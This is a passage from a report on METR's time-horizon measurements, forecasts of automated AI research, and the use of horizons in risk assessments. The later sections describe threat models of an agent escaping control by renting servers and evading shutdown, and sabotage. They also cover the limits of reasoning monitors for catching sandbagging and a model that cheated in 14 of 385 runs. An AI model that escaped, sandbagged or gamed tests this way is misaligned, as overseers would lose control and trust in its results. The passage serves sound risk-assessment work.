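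The work-month is so close that a gradual change in the growth rate hardly affects its projected date, but the projected dates for the work-year span more than a year. In the second row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months, and the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. An infinite horizon could only mean that the time a task takes humans no longer limited whether the agent could do it.

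Researchers may never be able to check the work-year date by METR's usual method. Having skilled people attempt a single 2,000-hour task four times would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the human testing in the original study. Greenblatt expects horizons to lose their clear meaning even earlier, once agents can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.

### How earlier projections turned out

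Several forecasters made projections early enough to compare with METR's value of 27 hours for November 2026.

| Projection | Date made | Horizon it implied | For when |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling time | March 2025 | about 7 hours | November 2026 |
| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time | August 2025 | about 15 hours | November 2026 |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours | end of 2026 |
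| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | over 100 hours | end of 2026 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* projected that agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years, between March 2027 and March 2029, if the six-year trend continued. It gave no figure for November 2026, but a seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon from one hour to about seven by then, and to 27 hours only at the end of 2027. Reaching 27 hours in November 2026 put progress about 13 months ahead of that trend. A 40-hour horizon now looks likely in early 2027, around the beginning of METR's range. The horizon can't show whether agents will then handle a wide range of week-long tasks outside software.

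METR had noticed that growth might be speeding up, and reported in the same announcement that a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025 data would bring the projected date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. Its main projection was too slow, but the actual rate since then, about 2.9 doublings a year, is within its stated range of one to four.

Greenblatt expected a horizon of two weeks, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028. A 170-day doubling time gives about 15 hours by November 2026 if it starts from GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes. METR later revised that horizon to 214 minutes, from which the same rate gives 24 hours, close to the actual 27. Greenblatt's error may therefore have come as much from the starting point as from the growth rate. A two-week horizon now looks likely between spring and autumn of 2027.

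The same post gave about a 25% chance that agents would do month-long tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028. This still looks unlikely, even though progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. If the present 80% horizon is 27 ÷ 5.6, or 4.8 hours, reaching a month (167 hours) takes 5.1 doublings. The horizon would have to double about every 2.6 months to get there in the remaining 13 months.

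In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours because recent growth seemed faster. Cotra gave an 80% chance of a result above 15 hours and an 80% chance of one below 40. Less than two months later, after METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

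The first forecast was much better by METR's figures. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours in November to about 35 by the end of December, which is above Cotra's median but within the original range. To reach 100 hours by then, it would have to double almost twice in six weeks.

The revised guess extrapolated reasonably from a doubtful starting point. Going from 12 hours to 100 between February and December requires a doubling time of about three and a half months, close to the rate METR later reported. The same growth from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, would have led to 44 hours. Cotra had warned that the 12-hour figure was noisy, and gave other reasons for the revision, including the compiler and browser projects. Even so, a single uncertain measurement seems to have moved the forecast too far.

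Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, and she said METR might be unable to create enough long tasks to measure the result. METR's November tasks are harder and some are more open-ended, so the horizon on the old kind of task could be longer than 27 hours. The projections from 2025 have the same problem, so the comparison can show large errors but isn't precise enough to show whether a 24-hour forecast was better than a 35-hour one.

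### Whether human time is the right unit

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay from 2025, argues that even perfectly measured horizons would be a poor guide to when AI will transform the world, because the time a task takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand and persuading a president to end a war would both take a long time, but for unrelated reasons, and practice at one would hardly help with the other.

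The essay's other main objection is that METR's tasks need automatic checks, which people can write only if they already know what would count as a solution. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, which also tend to be easier than tasks where nobody yet knows what a solution would look like. The essay compares forecasting from these tasks to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Canoes were bound to come before spacecraft, but knowing when people first built them would be very little help in predicting when the first rocket would fly.

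Readers of the essay replied that the trend could be useful without a theory behind it. One compared it to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Lower prediction error goes with better performance on many other tasks, though nobody derived this from first principles. The essay's author answered that scaling laws have much more evidence behind them, and that it is unclear what they imply about dates.

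Ord takes a position between the two. Human time allows very different tasks to be compared on one scale, and the trend is so clear that METR is probably measuring something real. But AI models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, and they can quickly do other work that would take a person extremely long, so human time can't explain all of AI's progress.

A co-author of METR's study objected that the essay had misdescribed how the study checked whether its results carry over to other work. The study had used messier tasks, another software benchmark and issues from METR's own code, among other checks. The essay's author agreed to correct the description but still thought the checks were narrow for judging whether horizons can predict when AI will be able to transform the world. Another reader thought METR's later comparison of different fields slightly strengthened the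 case that horizons grow at similar rates in many areas, but showed almost nothing about when AI could invent new science.

To predict when agents will do 167-hour software tasks, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue, and past projections of this kind have been wrong by months or about a year. There is no such record for scientific discovery, and no agreed time horizon at which agents could do it. To predict a date for that kind of ability, a forecaster needs a separate argument linking it to software tasks, which better horizon measurements can't provide.

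Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is an example from METR's data.

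Even if the steps are unequal, it is possible to predict when the horizon will reach 167 hours, because that event is the same on any scale. But unequal steps weaken the reason for expecting the line to stay straight. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder for an agent than 50-hour ones, as Cotra's argument suggests, steady improvement would make the horizon jump when it reaches that range. If month-long work needs a skill that agents lack, the horizon could stall there, even while agents kept improving at all shorter tasks.

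## From longer tasks to automated AI research

Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research within a year or two and then to speed up its own progress. The AI Futures Project has made this case in the most detail, and its forecast dates long depended on METR's time-horizon measurements. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose agents take over its coding and later the rest of its research.

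The group replaced the calculations behind that scenario with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the newer model, AI first automates coding. This first milestone, called Automated Coder, is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI then overtakes people in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. From then on, better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

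### Turning a horizon into a date

A forecast of Automated Coder from time horizons needs five inputs, and measurements support only the first two.

| Input | Recent value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | about 4.8 hours | Estimated from METR's 27 hours at 50% |
| Present doubling time | 4 to 4.5 months (April 2026) | METR's past results, plus a choice of which models to count |
| Change in the doubling time | Later doublings may be faster | Judgement |
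| Horizon at which coding counts as automated | One year of work at 80% success | Judgement |
| Gap between test tasks and real work | Part of the one-year requirement | Judgement |

The doubling time and the one-year requirement come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo set the requirement at one year after earlier setting it at three, which shows how loosely the evidence constrains it.

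By the projection formula, going from 4.8 hours to a 2,000-hour work-year takes 8.7 doublings. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 31 months, until mid-2029. Requiring three work-years instead of one would move the date to the end of 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, both dates fall in autumn 2028. The date therefore depends more on the assumption about growth than on whether the requirement is one work-year or three.

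The April forecast relied on a judgement that growth would speed up. The best measured 80% horizon was then about 70 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. By the same calculation, a steady doubling every 4 to 4.5 months would have brought it to one work-year between September 2029 and February 2030. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was mid-2028, over a year earlier.

Requiring a one-year horizon may be reasonable even though programmers rarely work on one task for that long, because the horizon is measured on test tasks and agents do worse on real ones. If the twelvefold gap estimated from OpenAI's internal results applied, a one-year horizon on tests would mean about one month on real work. With Naam's factor of 133, it would mean 15 hours. Nobody knows which gap will apply when horizons are that long.

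Writing for Redwood Research earlier in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of the year on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Yet Greenblatt gave slightly less than a 30% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. On this view, even a ten-year horizon on such tasks wouldn't show that AI research had been fully automated.

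### Forecasting from uplift

By August the group itself considered horizons a poor basis for the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponded to Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did, and people strongly disagreed about how much horizon growth would speed up.

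They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

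Uplift is easier to connect with automation than a time horizon is, but harder to measure. An internal survey at Anthropic in April found an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from METR's trial with developers, as roughly a lower bound. With the other two inputs unchanged, Automated Coder would arrive in September 2027 if present uplift is 4, and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

There are good reasons to distrust the survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for an uplift of 4 across all work, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included.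 Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase still implied an uplift above 2 for researchers, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagreed.

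The group's third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue and guesses how high it will be when coding is automated. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates, which he found somewhat reassuring. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices. The authors' overall forecasts differed far more than the methods did:

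| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### A simpler model without horizons

In February, Thomas Kwa had already proposed a forecast that doesn't use time horizons, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa mainly objected that a single input to the larger model, which sets how much faster each doubling becomes, could move the predicted arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

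Kwa's model starts from the share of research tasks that AI can do, *f*. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of the tasks doubles what each person gets done, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Research also needs computing power for experiments:

research output = (human labour ÷ (1 − *f*))^*α* × compute^*ζ*

The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and extra computing power help. Research makes AI software more efficient, so the same computing power produces more capable AI, which can do a larger share of the tasks. Another exponent, *β*, makes each improvement harder to find than the last.

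The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, increases. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. The steepness of the curve is much less certain. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range and a 240-million-fold increase at the slow end. Starting from 50% in January 2026, with growth fixed at 13-fold a year, automation would reach 99% in autumn 2028 in the fast case and mid-2033 in the slow one.

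The full model also includes the speed-up from automation and an eventual slowdown in the growth of computing power. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates every task, and still got 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035 in most simulations.

Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", and the model can hardly be tested on past data because AI automated so little research before 2025. The simpler model's inputs are therefore no better measured than the larger model's, but it is easier to see which guesses matter. The predicted date depends mainly on how steep the automation curve is and how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and much less on the split between labour and computing power.

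### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic on whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

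The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes unreleased models. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

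The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on several choices in the analysis. One choice is what date to use for the start of the faster period. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which discusses Anthropic's scores up to April, growth was 1.86 times faster if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it came with Opus 4.6. The second figure comes almost entirely from one unusually large jump, to Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but argues that the newer unreleased models rule this out.

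When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate their recent growth, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's main finding.

It is harder to tell how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

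Better training methods could be one such cause. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. A switch to a better method can speed up progress even if people do all the research. But Anthropic released its first reasoning models before October 2025, so METR's earlier period already includes part of that effect.

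Readers can't check the 80% figure. The opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic thought the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. The note also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence was least clear. The assessment is still stronger than a company's own claim, because outsiders saw the data and Anthropic did not control the conclusions.

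METR could not have answered its question with time horizons, because they are too imprecise to show a change in growth rate within a year, especially as METR changed its tasks during that year. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which means growth was only about 1.2 times as fast as under the 131-day doubling time METR had found for models released since 2023. That comparison covers public models from all companies and partly overlapping periods, so it doesn't contradict the finding about Anthropic.

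Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show what caused its growth. Horizons grow faster if a company buys more chips, finds a better training method or gets useful research from its agents, and only the last of these supports the forecast. To tell these causes apart, METR needed records of Anthropic's computing power, staff and use of AI.

ECI has weaknesses too. Its points may not represent equal steps in ability, and the score comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

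### What the forecasters concluded

The AI Futures Project revised its dates within a week. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. A rate 1.9 times the historical one is an increase of 0.9, and they attributed 80% of that increase, or about 0.7, to AI. Replacing 1.9 with the ends of METR's wider range gives a speedup from AI of between 1.24 and 2.6 times.

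A speed-up of 1.7 put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The authors responded by moving their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
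| Extrapolating staff's reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that is automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

None of the first four methods starts from a time horizon, so distrust of horizons isn't a reason to dismiss the latest forecast. A longer horizon from METR would also do little to confirm it.

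The February 2027 date is the weakest. Few of the model's original simulations had a speed-up as large as 1.7, so the date comes from unusual cases in a model that had just made a large error. The dates are later if the simulations must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

They also point out that making all progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. By Kwa's formula, with *α* at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, raising research output by a factor of 1.7 through labour alone would take 4.6 times as much labour. Speeding up total progress by the same factor would take even more, since some of that progress comes simply from using more computing power. So either agents had made Anthropic's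 researchers several times as productive by October, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI contributed less than METR guessed.

Forecasters disagreed about how surprising METR's result was. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while six weeks before METR's assessment Anthropic had reported at least 1.5.

### Automation without runaway growth

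Automating AI research soon would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) sees METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human abilities.

Progress can slow down even when AI does all the research, as an invented example shows. Suppose that computing power is fixed and the next generation of AI takes six months to develop. Each generation makes research 1.5 times as productive. If each new generation also requires 1.3 times as much research as the last, the three after that take 5.2, 4.5 and 3.9 months, and progress accelerates. If each requires 1.7 times as much, they take 6.8, 7.7 and 8.7 months, and progress slows down.

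Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links:

1. **Better AI supplies more research labour.** The recent gain in labour was large for a moderate rise in ECI, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. **More labour produces more research, even without more computing power.** Growth in computing power has not sped up, yet progress has roughly doubled in pace. This rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour from the start. The shortage could still matter later, particularly if some new methods appear only when companies train larger models.
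3. **More research produces better AI.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, for instance through reinforcement learning. This makes the link look slightly stronger.

The evidence for the first two links depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the speed-up. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts this guess should believe more strongly in the third link, because something must explain the faster progress. That is true of the past year, but if the explanation is one unusually productive training method, its effect could fade, and the third link would be no stronger in the long run.

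Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson concludes that it may or may not compound. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and thinks society is unprepared for that.

### The pace of organizations

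Faster AI research would also not change the rest of society at the same speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology. But they argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

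Medicine is one of their examples. AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients get a new drug only after clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues argue that better AI alone will not remove this delay, but they don't treat it as permanent and want researchers to work out how testing could be faster.

This argument is stronger for hospitals than for AI companies. An AI company can change its procedures quickly, has strong reasons to do so, and can run most of its experiments on computers. AI could therefore automate much of AI research in 2027 while most other work changes slowly.

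Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that AI research itself is close to automation. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work, and note that most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use work that is easy to check. In their own first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced, which suggests that these agents can't yet do such research.

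METR's assessment doesn't contradict this, since its conclusion covers well-specified tasks. Agents that can't write a publishable paper can still speed up a company's research by doing the coding while people choose the direction. At OpenAI, for example, agents were completing nearly half of the shorter research tasks staff gave them. The disagreement is about how long people will have to choose the direction. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers at choosing it in 2027, while Kapoor and colleagues see no sign that AI is improving that quickly at open-ended research.

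### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models and better scaffolds. If expert reviewers began to accept papers that agents had produced without people choosing the questions or rescuing failed projects, that would count heavily against the claim of a growing chasm. Refuting their view of institutions would require hospitals, courts and ordinary companies to reorganize about as fast as AI improved.

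The AI Futures Project changed its forecast largely because of one estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, so later estimates should be able to reverse the change. The February 2027 date comes from a model in which automation keeps speeding up progress, while the extrapolation of research taste assumes only that the recent pace continues. If METR repeated its assessment in mid-2027 and found the same pace as in 2026, that would count against the model but not the extrapolation. If it found that progress had slowed towards its old rate, both would look doubtful.

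Kwa lists ways to measure the inputs to the simpler model, including repeated trials of how much AI speeds people up and having older models attempt the work people now give to newer ones. If better models automated few additional tasks, the automation curve would be shallower than Kwa assumed. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress, or growth in computing power and staff slows from about 2030 and companies also find no new way to turn resources into better AI.

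The most useful evidence about Davidson's feedback loop would come from a company whose agents supplied much more research labour while its computing power grew at the usual rate. If its models improved no faster than before, computing power would be the bottleneck. Checking this would require the kind of internal data that Anthropic redacted.

Longer time horizons could still provide some evidence, depending on the tasks. In a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. Both groups agreed that AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would barely change their estimates, because many already expected it to happen by 2027. AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would matter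 more. Even then, both groups would consider a threefold speed-up unlikely, with median estimates of 20.5% among the experts and 18% among the superforecasters.

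## Using horizons in risk assessments

Assessors of catastrophic risk can use a short time horizon to argue that an agent is safe for now, because it can't do the long tasks that a disaster would require. They can also use a long horizon to argue that people should start preparing for danger. The first argument is stronger, but it has become hard to use for the leading models.

### Why a short horizon proves more than a long one

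Suppose an AI agent could escape human control only by renting its own servers, earning the money to pay for them and evading attempts to shut it down, and that this would take a skilled person months. An agent that usually fails at one-day software tasks almost certainly can't do it, so an assessor doesn't need to know whether it would try. An agent that usually succeeds at month-long software tasks has met only one of the requirements, because it would also need to have an opportunity, make the attempt and get past people's defences.

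Agents rarely do as well in messy situations as on clean test tasks. This gap weakens most claims based on long horizons, but it helps in risk assessments. METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what an agent could do in the real world, since an agent that fails under easy conditions will probably fail under harder ones.

The argument holds only if the test measured everything the agent can do. A poor scaffold, a low token limit or deliberate underperformance would make a capable agent look weak. The test tasks must also require the same abilities as causing the harm would, since horizons in different fields can differ by more than a factor of 100. And the measured horizon must be far enough below the dangerous level that the models a company builds before the next assessment will also be below it.

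Some harms don't require a long task, so a short horizon can't rule them out. An agent that writes much of a company's code might need only minutes to insert a security flaw, and a fraud might consist of a million short messages.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5

In August 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5, or models slightly better than it, could cause a catastrophe in any of three ways:

- **AI R&D automation:** agents make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or set off a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way.
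- **Rogue replication:** agents acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown.
- **Sabotage:** agents undermine the AI company that uses them.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to make AI R&D automation or rogue replication possible.

METR defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. On the original task suite, the horizon rose from 94 minutes to 137 between those two models, so another increase of the same proportion would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. The definition made the conclusion partly circular, because it covered future models only if they were not much more capable. METR acknowledged this problem in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and switched to a fixed period of six months.

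The November assessment shows how large the margin was. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. To project a worst case for April 2026, METR used bootstrapping to generate many plausible combinations of that horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. Only 2.5% of the combinations gave a horizon above 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR took as the worst case. METR thought most other ways of calculating it would give less than 20 hours.

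METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon, almost nine times GPT-5's, was too short for AI R&D automation or rogue replication. It didn't say what horizon would be long enough.

Its case for AI R&D automation starts from the time people spend checking an agent's work. Suppose reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes 15% of the time that writing it by hand would take. Even if the agent writes the code instantly, the programmer becomes at most 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7, times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires cutting checking time below 10%, which is safe only if the agent is very reliable. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

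Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because the agent would have to avoid detection by police and fraud investigators. At the time, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine or organize a simple party.

### Could the measured horizon be too low?

Overestimating a model's time horizon would only make this kind of assessment overcautious, but underestimating it could make a dangerous model look safe. METR therefore tested how much different choices would raise its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

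| Figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard measurement | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting successful cheating as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Worst-case projection for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Level METR considered still too short | 20 hours |

METR found that the model had unambiguously cheated in 14 of 385 runs. The standard measurement counts these runs as failures, but counting them as successes is more cautious when estimating an upper limit. With both changes, the upper end of the confidence interval was 17.4 hours, which is below 20 but leaves little room for growth.

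Neither the token budget nor the scaffold seemed to be limiting the model's performance. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond five million. The model did much worse with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with METR's, and its estimated horizon with Codex was below one hour.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to rule out. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI also filled in a checklist of assurances. For the later model, OpenAI stated, among other assurances, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these answers.

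METR also examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sandbagging, but only 31 of them came from ability tests. Its automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. If the monitor is as good at catching real cases, finding none in 31 transcripts rules out only a sandbagging rate above about 12%, with 95% confidence. The monitor would also miss any sandbagging that left no trace in the written reasoning. METR called its evidence weak and also relied on the match between its results, other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations.

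The most direct evidence came from two projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. One was a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text adventure game. Human graders scored the results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. This evidence doesn't depend on a fitted curve, but two projects are a very small sample.

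An agent can also sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon. GPT-5's original fitted line predicts about 15% success on 20-hour tasks. That might be enough to cause harm when only one attempt has to succeed and failures have no consequences, as in a cyberattack that someone can repeat until it works. The same success rate is much less worrying for METR's two main threats, because an escaped agent would have to keep avoiding mistakes and a company can't become ten times as fast with agents that usually fail.

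### After the margin was gone

The margin lasted only a few months. By March 2026, the interval Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, so METR could no longer be confident that the true value was below 20 hours. The 13-hour projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this didn't refute it, but the projection would have been a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

By then, the old suite was too close to saturation to show whether a model had passed 20 hours. METR's latest value, 27 hours on harder tasks, is about 12 times GPT-5's horizon.

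An assessor can no longer clear the leading models by pointing out that their horizons are below a level METR considered safe. Passing 20 hours doesn't mean these models are dangerous, though, because METR had judged only that a 20-hour horizon was too short for a model to be dangerous, and the November figure comes from different tasks.

The next table shows how short a horizon would have to be for a cautious assessor to use that argument again. It keeps 20 hours as the limit and adds one allowance at a time. For errors in the human times, it uses the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated.

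| Allowance | Longest acceptable measured horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 20 hours |
| The human times may be too short by a factor of 2.3 | 8.7 hours |
| Also, horizons double every 3.6 months for six months | 2.7 hours |
| Also, the company has unreleased models two months ahead | 1.9 hours |

The last row would have excluded even GPT-5. Adding up worst cases like this is stricter than METR's method, which combined the uncertainties statistically and used the slower growth of earlier years. Still, when growth is this fast, assessors have to reserve most of a margin for models that don't exist yet.

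An assessor could instead set a higher limit, but it would be harder to defend. If rogue replication required a horizon of 2,000 hours, the same allowances would permit a measured horizon of 186 hours, and today's models would pass easily. METR could defend 20 hours partly because it had watched weaker agents fail at ordinary jobs, whereas nobody has experience with a 2,000-hour agent.

METR has turned to evidence that bears more directly on the threat. In September 2026, it thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. METR tested the model, gave Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. Its later assessment from inside Anthropic used far more of the company's own information.

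That evidence also suggests that the leading companies are closer to METR's tenfold level than they were in 2025. By Kwa's formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred would take at least 4.6 times as much labour, or nearly half of the tenfold level. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses by both METR and Kwa.

Inside access makes the evidence more relevant, but it also involves material that outsiders can't check. Outsiders have reanalysed METR's time-horizon data, but they can't do the same with what Anthropic redacted. METR did secure the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

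### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Some have used task length as an early checkpoint. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set one at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A threshold in hours is easy to test, but it needs a separate argument that models will reach it before they become dangerous. No benchmark directly measures whether a model "can replace a junior researcher", though a threshold like that is closer to the danger.

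Companies also use ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes four sets of tasks used to test for AI self-improvement, including machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) and the replication of research papers (PaperBench). These tests produce scores instead of horizons, so a company has to decide which score is too high.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models, also sorts cybersecurity tasks by the skill they require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Skill levels capture rare expertise, which METR's measure deliberately leaves out. Expertise matters for security because even an attack that takes only an hour becomes much more common if it used to require one of a few specialists and anyone with an agent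 can now do it.

### Horizons for cyberattacks

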